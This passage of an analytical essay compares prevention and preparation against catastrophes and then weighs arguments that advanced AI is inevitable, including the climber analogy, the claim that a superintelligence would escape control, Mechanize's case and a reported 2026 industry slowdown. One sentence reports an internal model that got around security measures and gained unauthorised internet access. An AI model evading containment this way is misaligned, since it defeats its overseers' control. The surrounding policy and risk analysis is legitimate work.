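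The rule treats a certain loss of 50 as equal to an even chance of losing 100. People who dislike risk would rather have the certain loss, so they favour preparation more than the rule does. Suppose prevention lowers p from 0.9 to 0.8, while preparation lowers D from 100 to 88.9. Both bring the expected loss to about 80, but with prevention the worst outcome is still a loss of 100. Ehrlich and Yin therefore state that for such people, the last dollar spent on prevention should bring a larger proportional cut than the last dollar spent on preparation. How much larger depends on how much worse than proportional these people consider a very large loss.

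### Assuming that p is 1

Planners who treat the pandemic as unavoidable set p at 1, whatever anyone spends on prevention. This makes Δp zero, so prevention saves nothing in their calculation. Every inspection programme then fails the test, however cheap or effective it is, and any preparation that does any good ranks above it.

Rounding 0.9 up to 1 barely changes the estimated value of preparation, but it makes prevention look worthless. The planners would value the 5% cut in D at 5 instead of 4.5, and the cut in p at 0 instead of 10. They would therefore choose the cut in D, which saves less than half as much.

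The mistake is keeping p fixed, since a planner could start with p at 1 and still ask what would lower it. In the example, a policy that lowered p from 1 to 0.9 would save 10. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reason similarly about AI in *AI Survival Stories*. According to the reply *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), their method is that a decision-maker should first assume that powerful AI systems will destroy humanity, and then consider the outcomes in which something saves it.

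It also makes sense to assume the event will happen when the budget for preparation is already decided. A hospital that rehearses for a pandemic has to imagine one, and the rehearsal can show which equipment would run out first, but not whether the money would have done more good if spent on laboratory inspections.

People may undervalue prevention even if they never assume that p is 1. Using a theoretical model, Etner and Jeleva (2014) show in *Underestimation of probability modifications* that people who underreact to changes in probability invest less in prevention than people who judge the changes correctly. Someone who underreacts may see no change when a probability falls from 90% to 80%, because the event is "very likely" before and after.

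### Preparation when harm saturates early

Early saturation limits how much harm people can prevent by running less of a process, but a vaccine or a shelter can lower the harm at every amount. If the harm from an amount q follows the invented curve H(q) = 100q / (q + 1), then at q = 20, halving the amount reduces the harm from about 95 to 91, while a shelter that halves the harm at every amount reduces it to about 48. Preparation may therefore be worthwhile even when running less of the process is useless.

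A flat curve even makes preparation easier to plan. A town needs about the same number of vaccine doses whether the epidemic starts with one infected researcher or ten, so officials can choose the size of the stockpile without knowing how large the accident will be. When harm rises in proportion to the amount, as with a nerve gas leak, they may prepare for a small event and face a large one. But early saturation takes away time to adjust. If the first escape does most of the harm, the vaccine has to exist before the escape, or at least before the infection has spread far.

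### When one kind of spending affects the other

Some measures lower both p and D. If enough people have been vaccinated before an escape, the infection may die out before it becomes a pandemic, which lowers p. If it spreads anyway, fewer people fall seriously ill, which lowers D. Suppose a vaccination programme cuts p by 10% and D by 20%. In the example, p falls to 0.81 and D to 80, so the expected loss falls from 90 to 64.8, a saving of 25.2. An official who counted only the fall in D would put the saving at 18.

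Separate measures partly duplicate each other. Lowering p by 0.1 saves 10 and lowering D by 5% saves 4.5, but doing both saves 14 rather than 14.5, because a milder pandemic is slightly less worth preventing. For this reason, Ehrlich and Yin call the two measures substitutes, meaning that people who do more of one tend to do less of the other.

Insurance can weaken prevention further. In a passage quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, Ehrlich and Becker expected insurance to discourage self-protection when insurers can't observe how careful their customers are, because it would "narrow the differences between incomes in different states". Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance may instead encourage prevention if insurers can observe care and reward it with lower premiums.

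Laboratories could similarly take on more dangerous work because they have a stockpile of vaccine. Suppose p is 0.2 and the stockpile halves D, so that the expected loss falls from 20 to 10. If the laboratories then become careless enough to double p, the expected loss returns to 20. This danger is greatest for unlikely events, because a small p can increase by a larger factor. At p = 0.9, carelessness can raise p only to 1, so any preparation that cuts D by more than 10% still lowers the expected loss.

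Believing that harm is nearly certain can also encourage people to take risks, by making further care seem pointless. Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, tested this in Malawi. When Kerwin described the research on a World Bank blog, more than one in ten people there had HIV, yet people used condoms for only 12% of sex acts. He suspected that some were so frightened they had become fatalistic.

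This can be rational. Suppose someone has already had sex ten times with infected partners and believes that each act transmits the virus with probability x. The next act can infect them only if the first ten didn't, so the probability that it does is x(1 − x)^10. If x is 1%, the extra act adds about 0.9 percentage points to the chance of infection. If x is 10%, it adds 3.5 points. But if x is 50%, it adds only 0.05 points, because the person is almost certainly infected already. More fear therefore makes people more careful up to a point, after which it makes them less careful.

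Kerwin told randomly chosen people the true average risk of transmission, which is low. Sexual activity rose slightly on average but fell sharply among those who had believed the risk was very high. In an earlier version of the paper, Kerwin (2018) estimated that a 1% rise in perceived risk lowered sexual risk-taking by 2.3% among people with the lowest initial beliefs and raised it by 2.9% among those with the highest.

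This experiment is better evidence on fatalism than most, because it changed people's beliefs about a real danger. It applies to people who think the harm may already have happened to them. A laboratory director who believes the virus has probably escaped already might see little reason to keep containing it, but a director who expects a pandemic in twenty years isn't in that position.

When several countries share a danger, each may also prefer preparation for selfish reasons. Suppose a pandemic has probability p = 0.9 and would cost each of ten countries 10 units of money. One country can spend a unit on inspecting its own laboratories and lower p by 0.1, which saves the ten countries an expected 10 units in total but saves that country only 1. Or it can spend the unit on vaccines for its own people and cut its own loss from a pandemic by 20%, which saves it an expected 1.8 units. It will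 buy the vaccines, though the inspections would save more than five times as much overall.

Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) found a similar result for insured individuals whom others can contaminate. These individuals invest too little in self-protection if they can't coordinate. So if every country prepares and few prevent, the reason may only be that they have no agreement, and their spending is poor evidence that prevention doesn't work.

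### When nobody would survive

Preparation helps least against extinction. If everyone would die regardless of what people had stored or built, preparation would not reduce the damage (ΔD is zero), so any real cut in the probability p is worth more. Insurance would be useless too, because nobody would be left to receive the payments.

Whether anyone could survive depends on the threat. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1%, and spending a certain amount on prevention would lower it to 0.99%, a proportional cut of 1%. Spending the same amount on a shelter would give a 2% chance that, if the catastrophe happened, enough people would survive to rebuild. If their survival avoided half of the loss, the shelter would cut the expected size of the loss by 1%, and the two options would be equally good. Someone who cares mostly about future generations might say that survival avoids nearly all of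 the loss, which would make the shelter about twice as good as prevention.

A shelter might give much less protection against mirror bacteria that stayed in the soil forever, because the survivors would eventually have to come out.

### A climb to Armageddon

If we assume that failure is certain, trying to prevent it can look worse than doing nothing. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) makes this argument about AI using the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first. She will break a few bones if she falls without it but may die if she uses it, so the bystander shouldn't give it to her.

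The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one expects the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected level of power at the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

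It follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, since sterilising doesn't obviously make the instruments more dangerous over time.

In the argument, the probability of failure, p, stays at 1 and the loss, D, grows with delay, so a measure that only postpones the failure has a negative expected value. Suppose the loss is 10 for each year the system has been growing, up to a ceiling of 100. Postponing the first failure from year 2 to year 7 raises the loss from 20 to 70. But postponing it from year 12 to year 17 leaves the loss at 100 and gives everyone five more years before the failure.

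Early saturation therefore undercuts the second premise. If the amount of the process is the power of the AI system, early saturation means that the loss comes close to its ceiling while the system is still weak. An early disaster would then be nearly as bad as a later one, so delay adds almost nothing to the loss and may even reduce it if somebody develops a defence in the meantime. Similarly, a climber who is already high enough for a fall to kill her should get the chalk, because it delays the fall and keeps her alive longer.

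Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only up to a height from which a fall might be fatal. They doubt that AI has such a maximum, since it could go beyond killing everyone and "enslave and torture us for eternity". If they are right, the harm from AI doesn't saturate early, and keeping systems weak would offer real protection. So nobody can consistently use the climber analogy to argue against delay and early saturation to argue against partial execution, at least when both arguments concern the same harm over the same range of power.

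One of the three kinds of reply that Cappelen and colleagues discuss comes from optimists, who reject the first premise because they think safety could improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than destruction, and that even a brief period in which danger outpaces safety could be disastrous. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect. But if the yearly chance of failure falls fast enough, failure can remain possible every year without being certain to happen eventually. These reasons don't settle whether the chance falls that fast.

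Others object that the argument accounts only for the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first successful attack will then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. They accept this, but reply that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe will happen whatever people do. They also say that saving people along the way might bring the catastrophe forward, since AI that seemed safe would attract more money. Both points are reasonable, but they make the effect of a safety measure uncertain, and the original argument depends on that effect being bad.

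The remaining reply is to soften the fall. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures that do this, such as antivirals against a virus that an AI system is about to release. They worry that such measures might also delay failures until they are worse, or make the timing of failures more variable. They make an exception for handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab on the way down. With handles, she may climb higher and still expect a less severe fall. The handles lower both p and D, as vaccination can, so the argument does not apply to them.

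In an online discussion of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, one reader raised the simpler objection that the main safety measure people argue for is pausing or halting AI development, which is more like asking the climber to come down than handing her chalk. The paper leaves room for this, because it lists a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies its argument might support. But if a ban could keep the climber at four feet or get her back to the ground, then her fall was never certain.

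## The argument applied to advanced AI

Hardly anyone who writes about AI defends all five steps of the inevitability thesis. Most people who think a single AI system could do the worst harm want governments to stop companies from building it. Those who argue at length that nobody can stop it tend to welcome the result.

### One system is enough

A superintelligence would be an AI system that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the first one would cause human extinction, no matter who builds it. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their central claim is that people would lose control of such a system by default. The usual reasoning is that companies train AI systems instead of writing them line by line,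 so nobody can be sure what goals a system has picked up. People may get no chance to correct a system that has the wrong goals and is far more capable than they are.

For advanced AI, the amount is the number of superintelligences. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the first would kill everyone, so a second could do no further harm. That would make advanced AI a very clear case of early saturation.

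Yet they reject steps 4 and 5. Their book's title begins with "if", and they write on its website that it is "not too late to change course". Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would consider the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes him as calling anything else "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

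So early saturation leads them to insist on zero, whereas supporters of the inevitability thesis give up on it. Insisting on zero is consistent, but the remark about a consolation prize goes too far. Even a treaty that collapsed after fifteen years could postpone the first superintelligence, and researchers might use the time to learn how to control one. An online essay, *Book Review*, spells out conditions that the book's title omits. The claim is that everyone dies if somebody builds a superintelligence "under anything like present conditions" and with anything close to current techniques. If techniques can improve, delay is valuable even to someone who agrees with the rest of the book.

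The harm also saturates early only if the amount is measured by the number of superintelligences. If it is measured by the ability of the most capable system, the risk of extinction stays low up to some unknown level of ability and then jumps, on this view, since today's systems haven't killed everyone. Below that level, partial execution would work, just as a small release of a threshold-dependent gene drive dies out. Suppose the dangerous level is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0, today's best systems, to 10. Stopping at 4 carries a 40% chance of disaster, and stopping at 2 carries a 20% chance. The expected harm then rises in a straight line with ability, so every reduction in ability helps.

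Others doubt that one superintelligence would be enough. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. If Yudkowsky and Soares are 80% likely to be right on each question, and the three are independent, they are only about 51% likely to be right on all three. That would still be a terrifying risk, but much less than the certainty in the title. *Book Review* agrees with the book but would add "probably" before "dies".

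Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, cannot build a superintelligence. He wrote it in September 2026, the day after several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. If Newport is right, the number of superintelligences stays at zero even without any policy, at least for now. But his claim covers only two companies, while the inevitability thesis covers everyone who might try later.

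### Harms that grow with use

Many other harms from AI grow with how much of it people use. One cleaning robot replaces roughly one cleaner, and a thousand replace roughly a thousand. Automated scams and the electricity that data centres consume also increase with use. Partial execution therefore causes only part of these harms.

The speed of job loss also matters. If careers last forty years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. A technology that removed 2% of jobs a year could in principle do so without employers dismissing anyone, although young people would find fewer openings. If it removed 10% a year, employers would have to dismiss people.

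Job loss may do most of its harm near the end of the process. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) considers a world in which AI outcompetes people at every job and governments tax the AI economy to pay everyone an income. He asks why a state would keep paying people who can neither strike nor rebel, and concludes that economically useless people will also be powerless. On this account, when AI has taken a tenth of the jobs, the remaining workers can still strike, and they lose most of their bargaining power only when the last jobs disappear. Stopping halfway would therefore avoid most of the harm that worries Borretti.

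### Mechanize's case

The start-up Mechanize aims to automate the whole economy. *The future of AI is already written*, by its founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose now. It compares civilisation to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop.

Barnett and colleagues begin with examples of simultaneous discovery. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues think AI fits this pattern. They infer from the chipmaker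 Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

Barnett and colleagues also cite historical evidence that separate societies end up with similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed apart from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet both societies had irrigation, cities on rectangular grids, money, the number zero, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

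Proponents of the inevitability thesis use economic incentives to explain why restraint fails. They argue that people can restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, whereas nothing replaces nuclear weapons. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. Human cloning seems to be a counterexample, but proponents reply that it would take many decades to give a country any advantage, and that only one generation has passed since it became possible. AI, they argue, could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so a country that refused it would quickly fall behind.

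Barnett and colleagues welcome this outcome. They expect it to bring great wealth and medical cures that could lengthen billions of lives. They end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists their essay "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" among the critiques of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their argument supports steps 3 and 4 without steps 1 and 2. It concerns a large amount of AI, because automating the economy requires systems in every workplace.

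Anthropic comes closer to combining the two halves. In a statement quoted in Lawfare, the company described AI as possibly one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but said that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have developers who care about safety in the lead. This is a careful version of the argument that someone else will do it, because it adds that the others would be more reckless. The argument works only if powerful AI really is coming regardless, and a leading company's own actions affect whether that is true.

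### Replies to Mechanize

In *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply on the Cosmos Institute's blog, start-up founder Luke Drago compares the essay's view of technology to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use wheels for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts, but Drago replies that people can push carts. Ancient Greek craftsmen built a geared computer for tracking the heavens, and then nobody made anything as complex for well over a thousand years.

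These cases count against the claim that every society develops the same technologies in the same order. But they do little to weaken step 3, which requires only that someone somewhere goes ahead, as the Spanish did with carts while Aztec porters carried loads on their backs.

Drago's more useful example is renewable energy. Solar and wind power were too expensive to compete with coal until governments subsidised them and engineers made them cheap. He hopes investors will do the same for AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. Job losses grow with the use of AI that replaces workers, so a good substitute could prevent many of them. But cheap solar panels haven't closed every coal plant, so a substitute would do much less against a harm that needs only one superintelligence.

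He also objects that Mechanize's position is unfalsifiable, because it judges whether a technology offered a decisive advantage by whether people developed it. This is a fair criticism of how Barnett and colleagues treat cloning, since they say one generation is too short a test but don't say how many would be enough.

Drago also makes a weaker objection, that people who truly believe their cause is inevitable have no need to work for it. He compares Mechanize to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet urging people to start one. But someone can consistently believe that a thing is certain to happen and work to make it happen sooner, and Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want to hasten automation.

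Two replies on an online forum emphasize human choice more. One argues that history depends on a few decisions and gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. In 1983 he correctly judged a warning of five American missiles to be a false alarm, and a different officer might have passed it on. The example shows that one person can prevent a catastrophe. But if single decisions matter so much, one reckless developer can also cause a catastrophe that everyone else has avoided causing.

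The other reply is that humanity could become better at acting together and then choose which technologies to develop. A critic answered that this might take a century or more, while the dangers of AI may arrive within decades. That is a serious difficulty, though an agreement about AI would require much less than a generally wiser civilisation. A third participant observed that a car will stop whether the driver brakes or hits a wall, so even when an outcome is certain, there is still an important choice about how it happens.

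### How few developers there are

Borretti's main objection to inevitability is that so few people could bring about a superintelligence. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. By his count there are in effect two leading AI companies, both in the same city, and they spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move slightly ahead. So few people can make such advances that they keep moving from one company to another. Only the United States and China are competing.

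He also objects to the word "inevitable" because it covers the whole future, in which almost anything will happen. He would rather call something "10-inevitable", meaning certain within ten years, so that people can argue about a definite claim. He says that arguing people should build a superintelligence today because somebody eventually will is like asking, "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?"

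However, a small number of developers isn't enough to make success unlikely. In the earlier example, three developers were enough to make it nearly certain that at least one would succeed. The small number does make agreement and enforcement easier, because four companies are much easier to inspect than four thousand.

Some people argue that if American companies stop, Chinese ones will carry on. Borretti replies that China's leaders can also understand why a superintelligence would be a disaster, and that they don't want to die either. This is a reason to expect them to want an agreement, but it doesn't guarantee that they will assess the danger the same way, or that either country could verify what the other was doing.

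The number of developers may also grow. Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and modify, so governments cannot recall them by passing a law later. The cost of reaching a given level of ability tends to fall as chips and training methods improve. Suppose the first dangerous system costs $100 billion to train, and the cost of matching it halves every year. Matching it would cost about $3 billion after five years and about $100 million after ten, which thousands of companies and many governments could afford.

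At the same time, each advance beyond the best existing system has become more expensive. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, an article in Chinese, quotes the journalist Reed Albergotti as saying that expanding AI's abilities takes exponentially more money. Both trends can continue together. If only systems more powerful than today's are dangerous, few companies can build the first dangerous one in the near future, and governments know which companies to watch. A halt would have to cover more and more developers over time, unless it also limited access to chips or slowed the research that makes training cheaper.

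Borretti therefore has a good case against inevitability within ten years and a weaker one within fifty. He adds that modern governments already restrict harmless activities such as building houses, and concludes, "We can absolutely regulate building a god." But a town council can decide on its own whether to allow a house, whereas a rule on superintelligence would have to bind companies in at least two rival countries.

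### Talk of inevitability

Borretti also thinks AI companies have little political power to oppose regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Leach studied about 15 hours of recordings from six hearings on AI oversight, which a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 with 21 witnesses. She classified the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped their statements into themes.

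One of her three main themes was that AI is inevitable. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" because people can easily send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker also used the genie metaphor. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush without law enforcement.

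Dally's image fits software that companies have already released. It has little bearing on a more powerful system that nobody has trained yet, because training it would need huge numbers of chips, many of them made by his own company. Leach also notes a tension in the industry's testimony, since its representatives called AI unstoppable but warned that strict rules would hold back its development.

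Her study shows that leading senators heard and repeated the idea, but she gives representative quotations instead of counts, so it doesn't show how common the idea was. The share of industry witnesses is also unclear. She puts it at ten of sixteen participants, but her own list has 21 witnesses, eight from industry alone and five more with a partial or former connection. Some of her examples depend heavily on interpretation. She concedes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, never explicitly called AI inevitable, but thinks he assumed it was when he discussed only how and when to release it. The hearings also can't show whether belief in inevitability stopped Congress from acting, since Blumenthal may just have been counting votes. At least two witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for a pause.

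In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) make a stronger claim about the effects of such beliefs. Their conceptual study compares the writings of "transformationalists", who think that AI as capable as people is coming and will transform society, with those of "skeptics", who doubt it. They find that the two sides disagree mainly about history and only partly about computers. They argue that being certain of the transformation requires being sure that machines can be intelligent, that long-run historical patterns will hold, and that technology will keep growing exponentially.

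People have misread such patterns before. The historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The forecaster Theodore Modis, a sceptic, fitted a curve that levels off to internet use in the early 2000s and expected use to settle at about 72% of Americans, but it has since passed 90%.

One of Fisher and Severini's conditions is too strict for judging danger. Building one superintelligence would take only enough progress to reach it, and growth could stop the next day. The condition suits the claims of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who extends an exponential law from the Big Bang into the far future, much better than those of someone who expects ten more years of improvement.

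They conclude that if AI as capable as people becomes inevitable, the main reason will be that enough powerful competitors believed it was and so raced to be first. This is plausible, but they don't test it. As in the example of the two laboratories, it is true only if each company would rather hold back when its rivals do.

An online essay, *AI is not inevitable*, predicts that as more people recognise the dangers, inevitability will become the only argument left against stopping. Barnett and colleagues already make another argument, based on the benefits they expect from automation. But the essay is right that someone can oppose building a superintelligence now without believing it would kill everyone.

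### The slowdown of 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must control the pace of the most advanced development. Altman agreed almost at once. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, even if it reduced growth, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that putting the agreement into practice is harder than reaching it.

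OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic followed on 30 November, putting off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, stressed that no incident had prompted the delay.

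UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and that Anthropic will extend it if security hasn't improved enough by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for part of the lost time.

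These events count against the idea that competition forces every company to go as fast as it can. Both companies slowed down even though they acknowledged that doing so would put them at a disadvantage to their rivals. Investors didn't punish Anthropic, at least on the first day. Its shares rose 16%, though it also joined a major stock index that day.

If one company pauses, the delay to superintelligence depends on how close its rivals are. Suppose Anthropic is on course to reach a dangerous level of ability first, with a rival one week behind. If Anthropic alone waits six weeks, the rival gets there first, one week later than Anthropic would have. If the rival is two months behind, the delay is the full six weeks. A pause by a company that isn't in the lead causes no delay, unless its example persuades the leader to wait too. If every company waits six weeks, the delay is six weeks regardless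 of the gaps between them.

Companies can't easily agree to wait together, however, because rivals who jointly slow their products may be acting as a cartel under American antitrust law. Amodei has said that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google already face a lawsuit for allegedly agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and improve them more slowly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry should slow down. His company sells the chips and would get fewer orders if there were fewer new models.

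Amodei therefore wants a law, which he calls the only way to ensure that everyone complies. President Trump has said he will do nothing to "stifle" AI, and has called claims about its risks a "hoax". On 29 September he published an accord that six American companies signed. They agreed to monitor their models, set up internal safety teams, let outsiders assess their work and report the results to a board committee. These commitments are voluntary, and none limits the pace of development. But the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may give them some of the legal cover Amodei asked for.

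Trump's refusal is poor evidence of inevitability, because a president can change policy or be replaced. The accord says its measures might later become law. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. In October, more than 60 popular online creators launched a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. If such an agreement covered only American companies, developers elsewhere could catch up while it lasted.

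Amodei and OpenAI's leaders have proposed different kinds of limit. Amodei worries most about a process in which each model builds a better successor without human help. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the field before using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei would like a law requiring an initial wait of about 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. The effect of a wait depends on how quickly one model could otherwise produce the next. The table assumes that work on the next model can't begin until the wait is over.

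| Time a model needs to produce the next one | New models a year, no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 4 |

A 14-day wait slows development most when development is fastest. It hardly matters when each model takes half a year to develop, but it cuts the number of new models by two thirds when each takes a week. The slowdown would be smaller in practice because people could keep working with older models during the wait.

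Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become, and raising the limit as safety methods improve. This is partial execution by level of ability, and it makes sense if the danger begins somewhere above the limit. Ability is hard to measure, though. OpenAI suggested using how accurately a model predicts the next piece of a text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate this differently. Their results are therefore hard to compare, and an inspector couldn't easily tell whether two companies were obeying the same limit.

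Nobody has stopped for good. OpenAI's leaders say they would rather give up superintelligence than create it at the expense of human control, but they haven't yet had to choose. Anthropic intends to resume training once its safeguards are good enough. A six-week delay is also compatible with Mechanize's essay, in which the company accepts that a valuable technology can be delayed and denies only that people can give it up permanently. Testing that claim would take much longer than one autumn.

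In his November essay, Amodei wrote that people can never reduce the risks of AI to "precisely zero", but that the right choices can make them "very small". If a single failure is enough to cause the harm, how small the risk per model needs to be depends on how many models companies train. Suppose each new frontier model has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If companies train 20 such models a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is 18%. Training half as many would lower it to about 10%, and cutting the risk per model to 0.01% would lower it to 2%.
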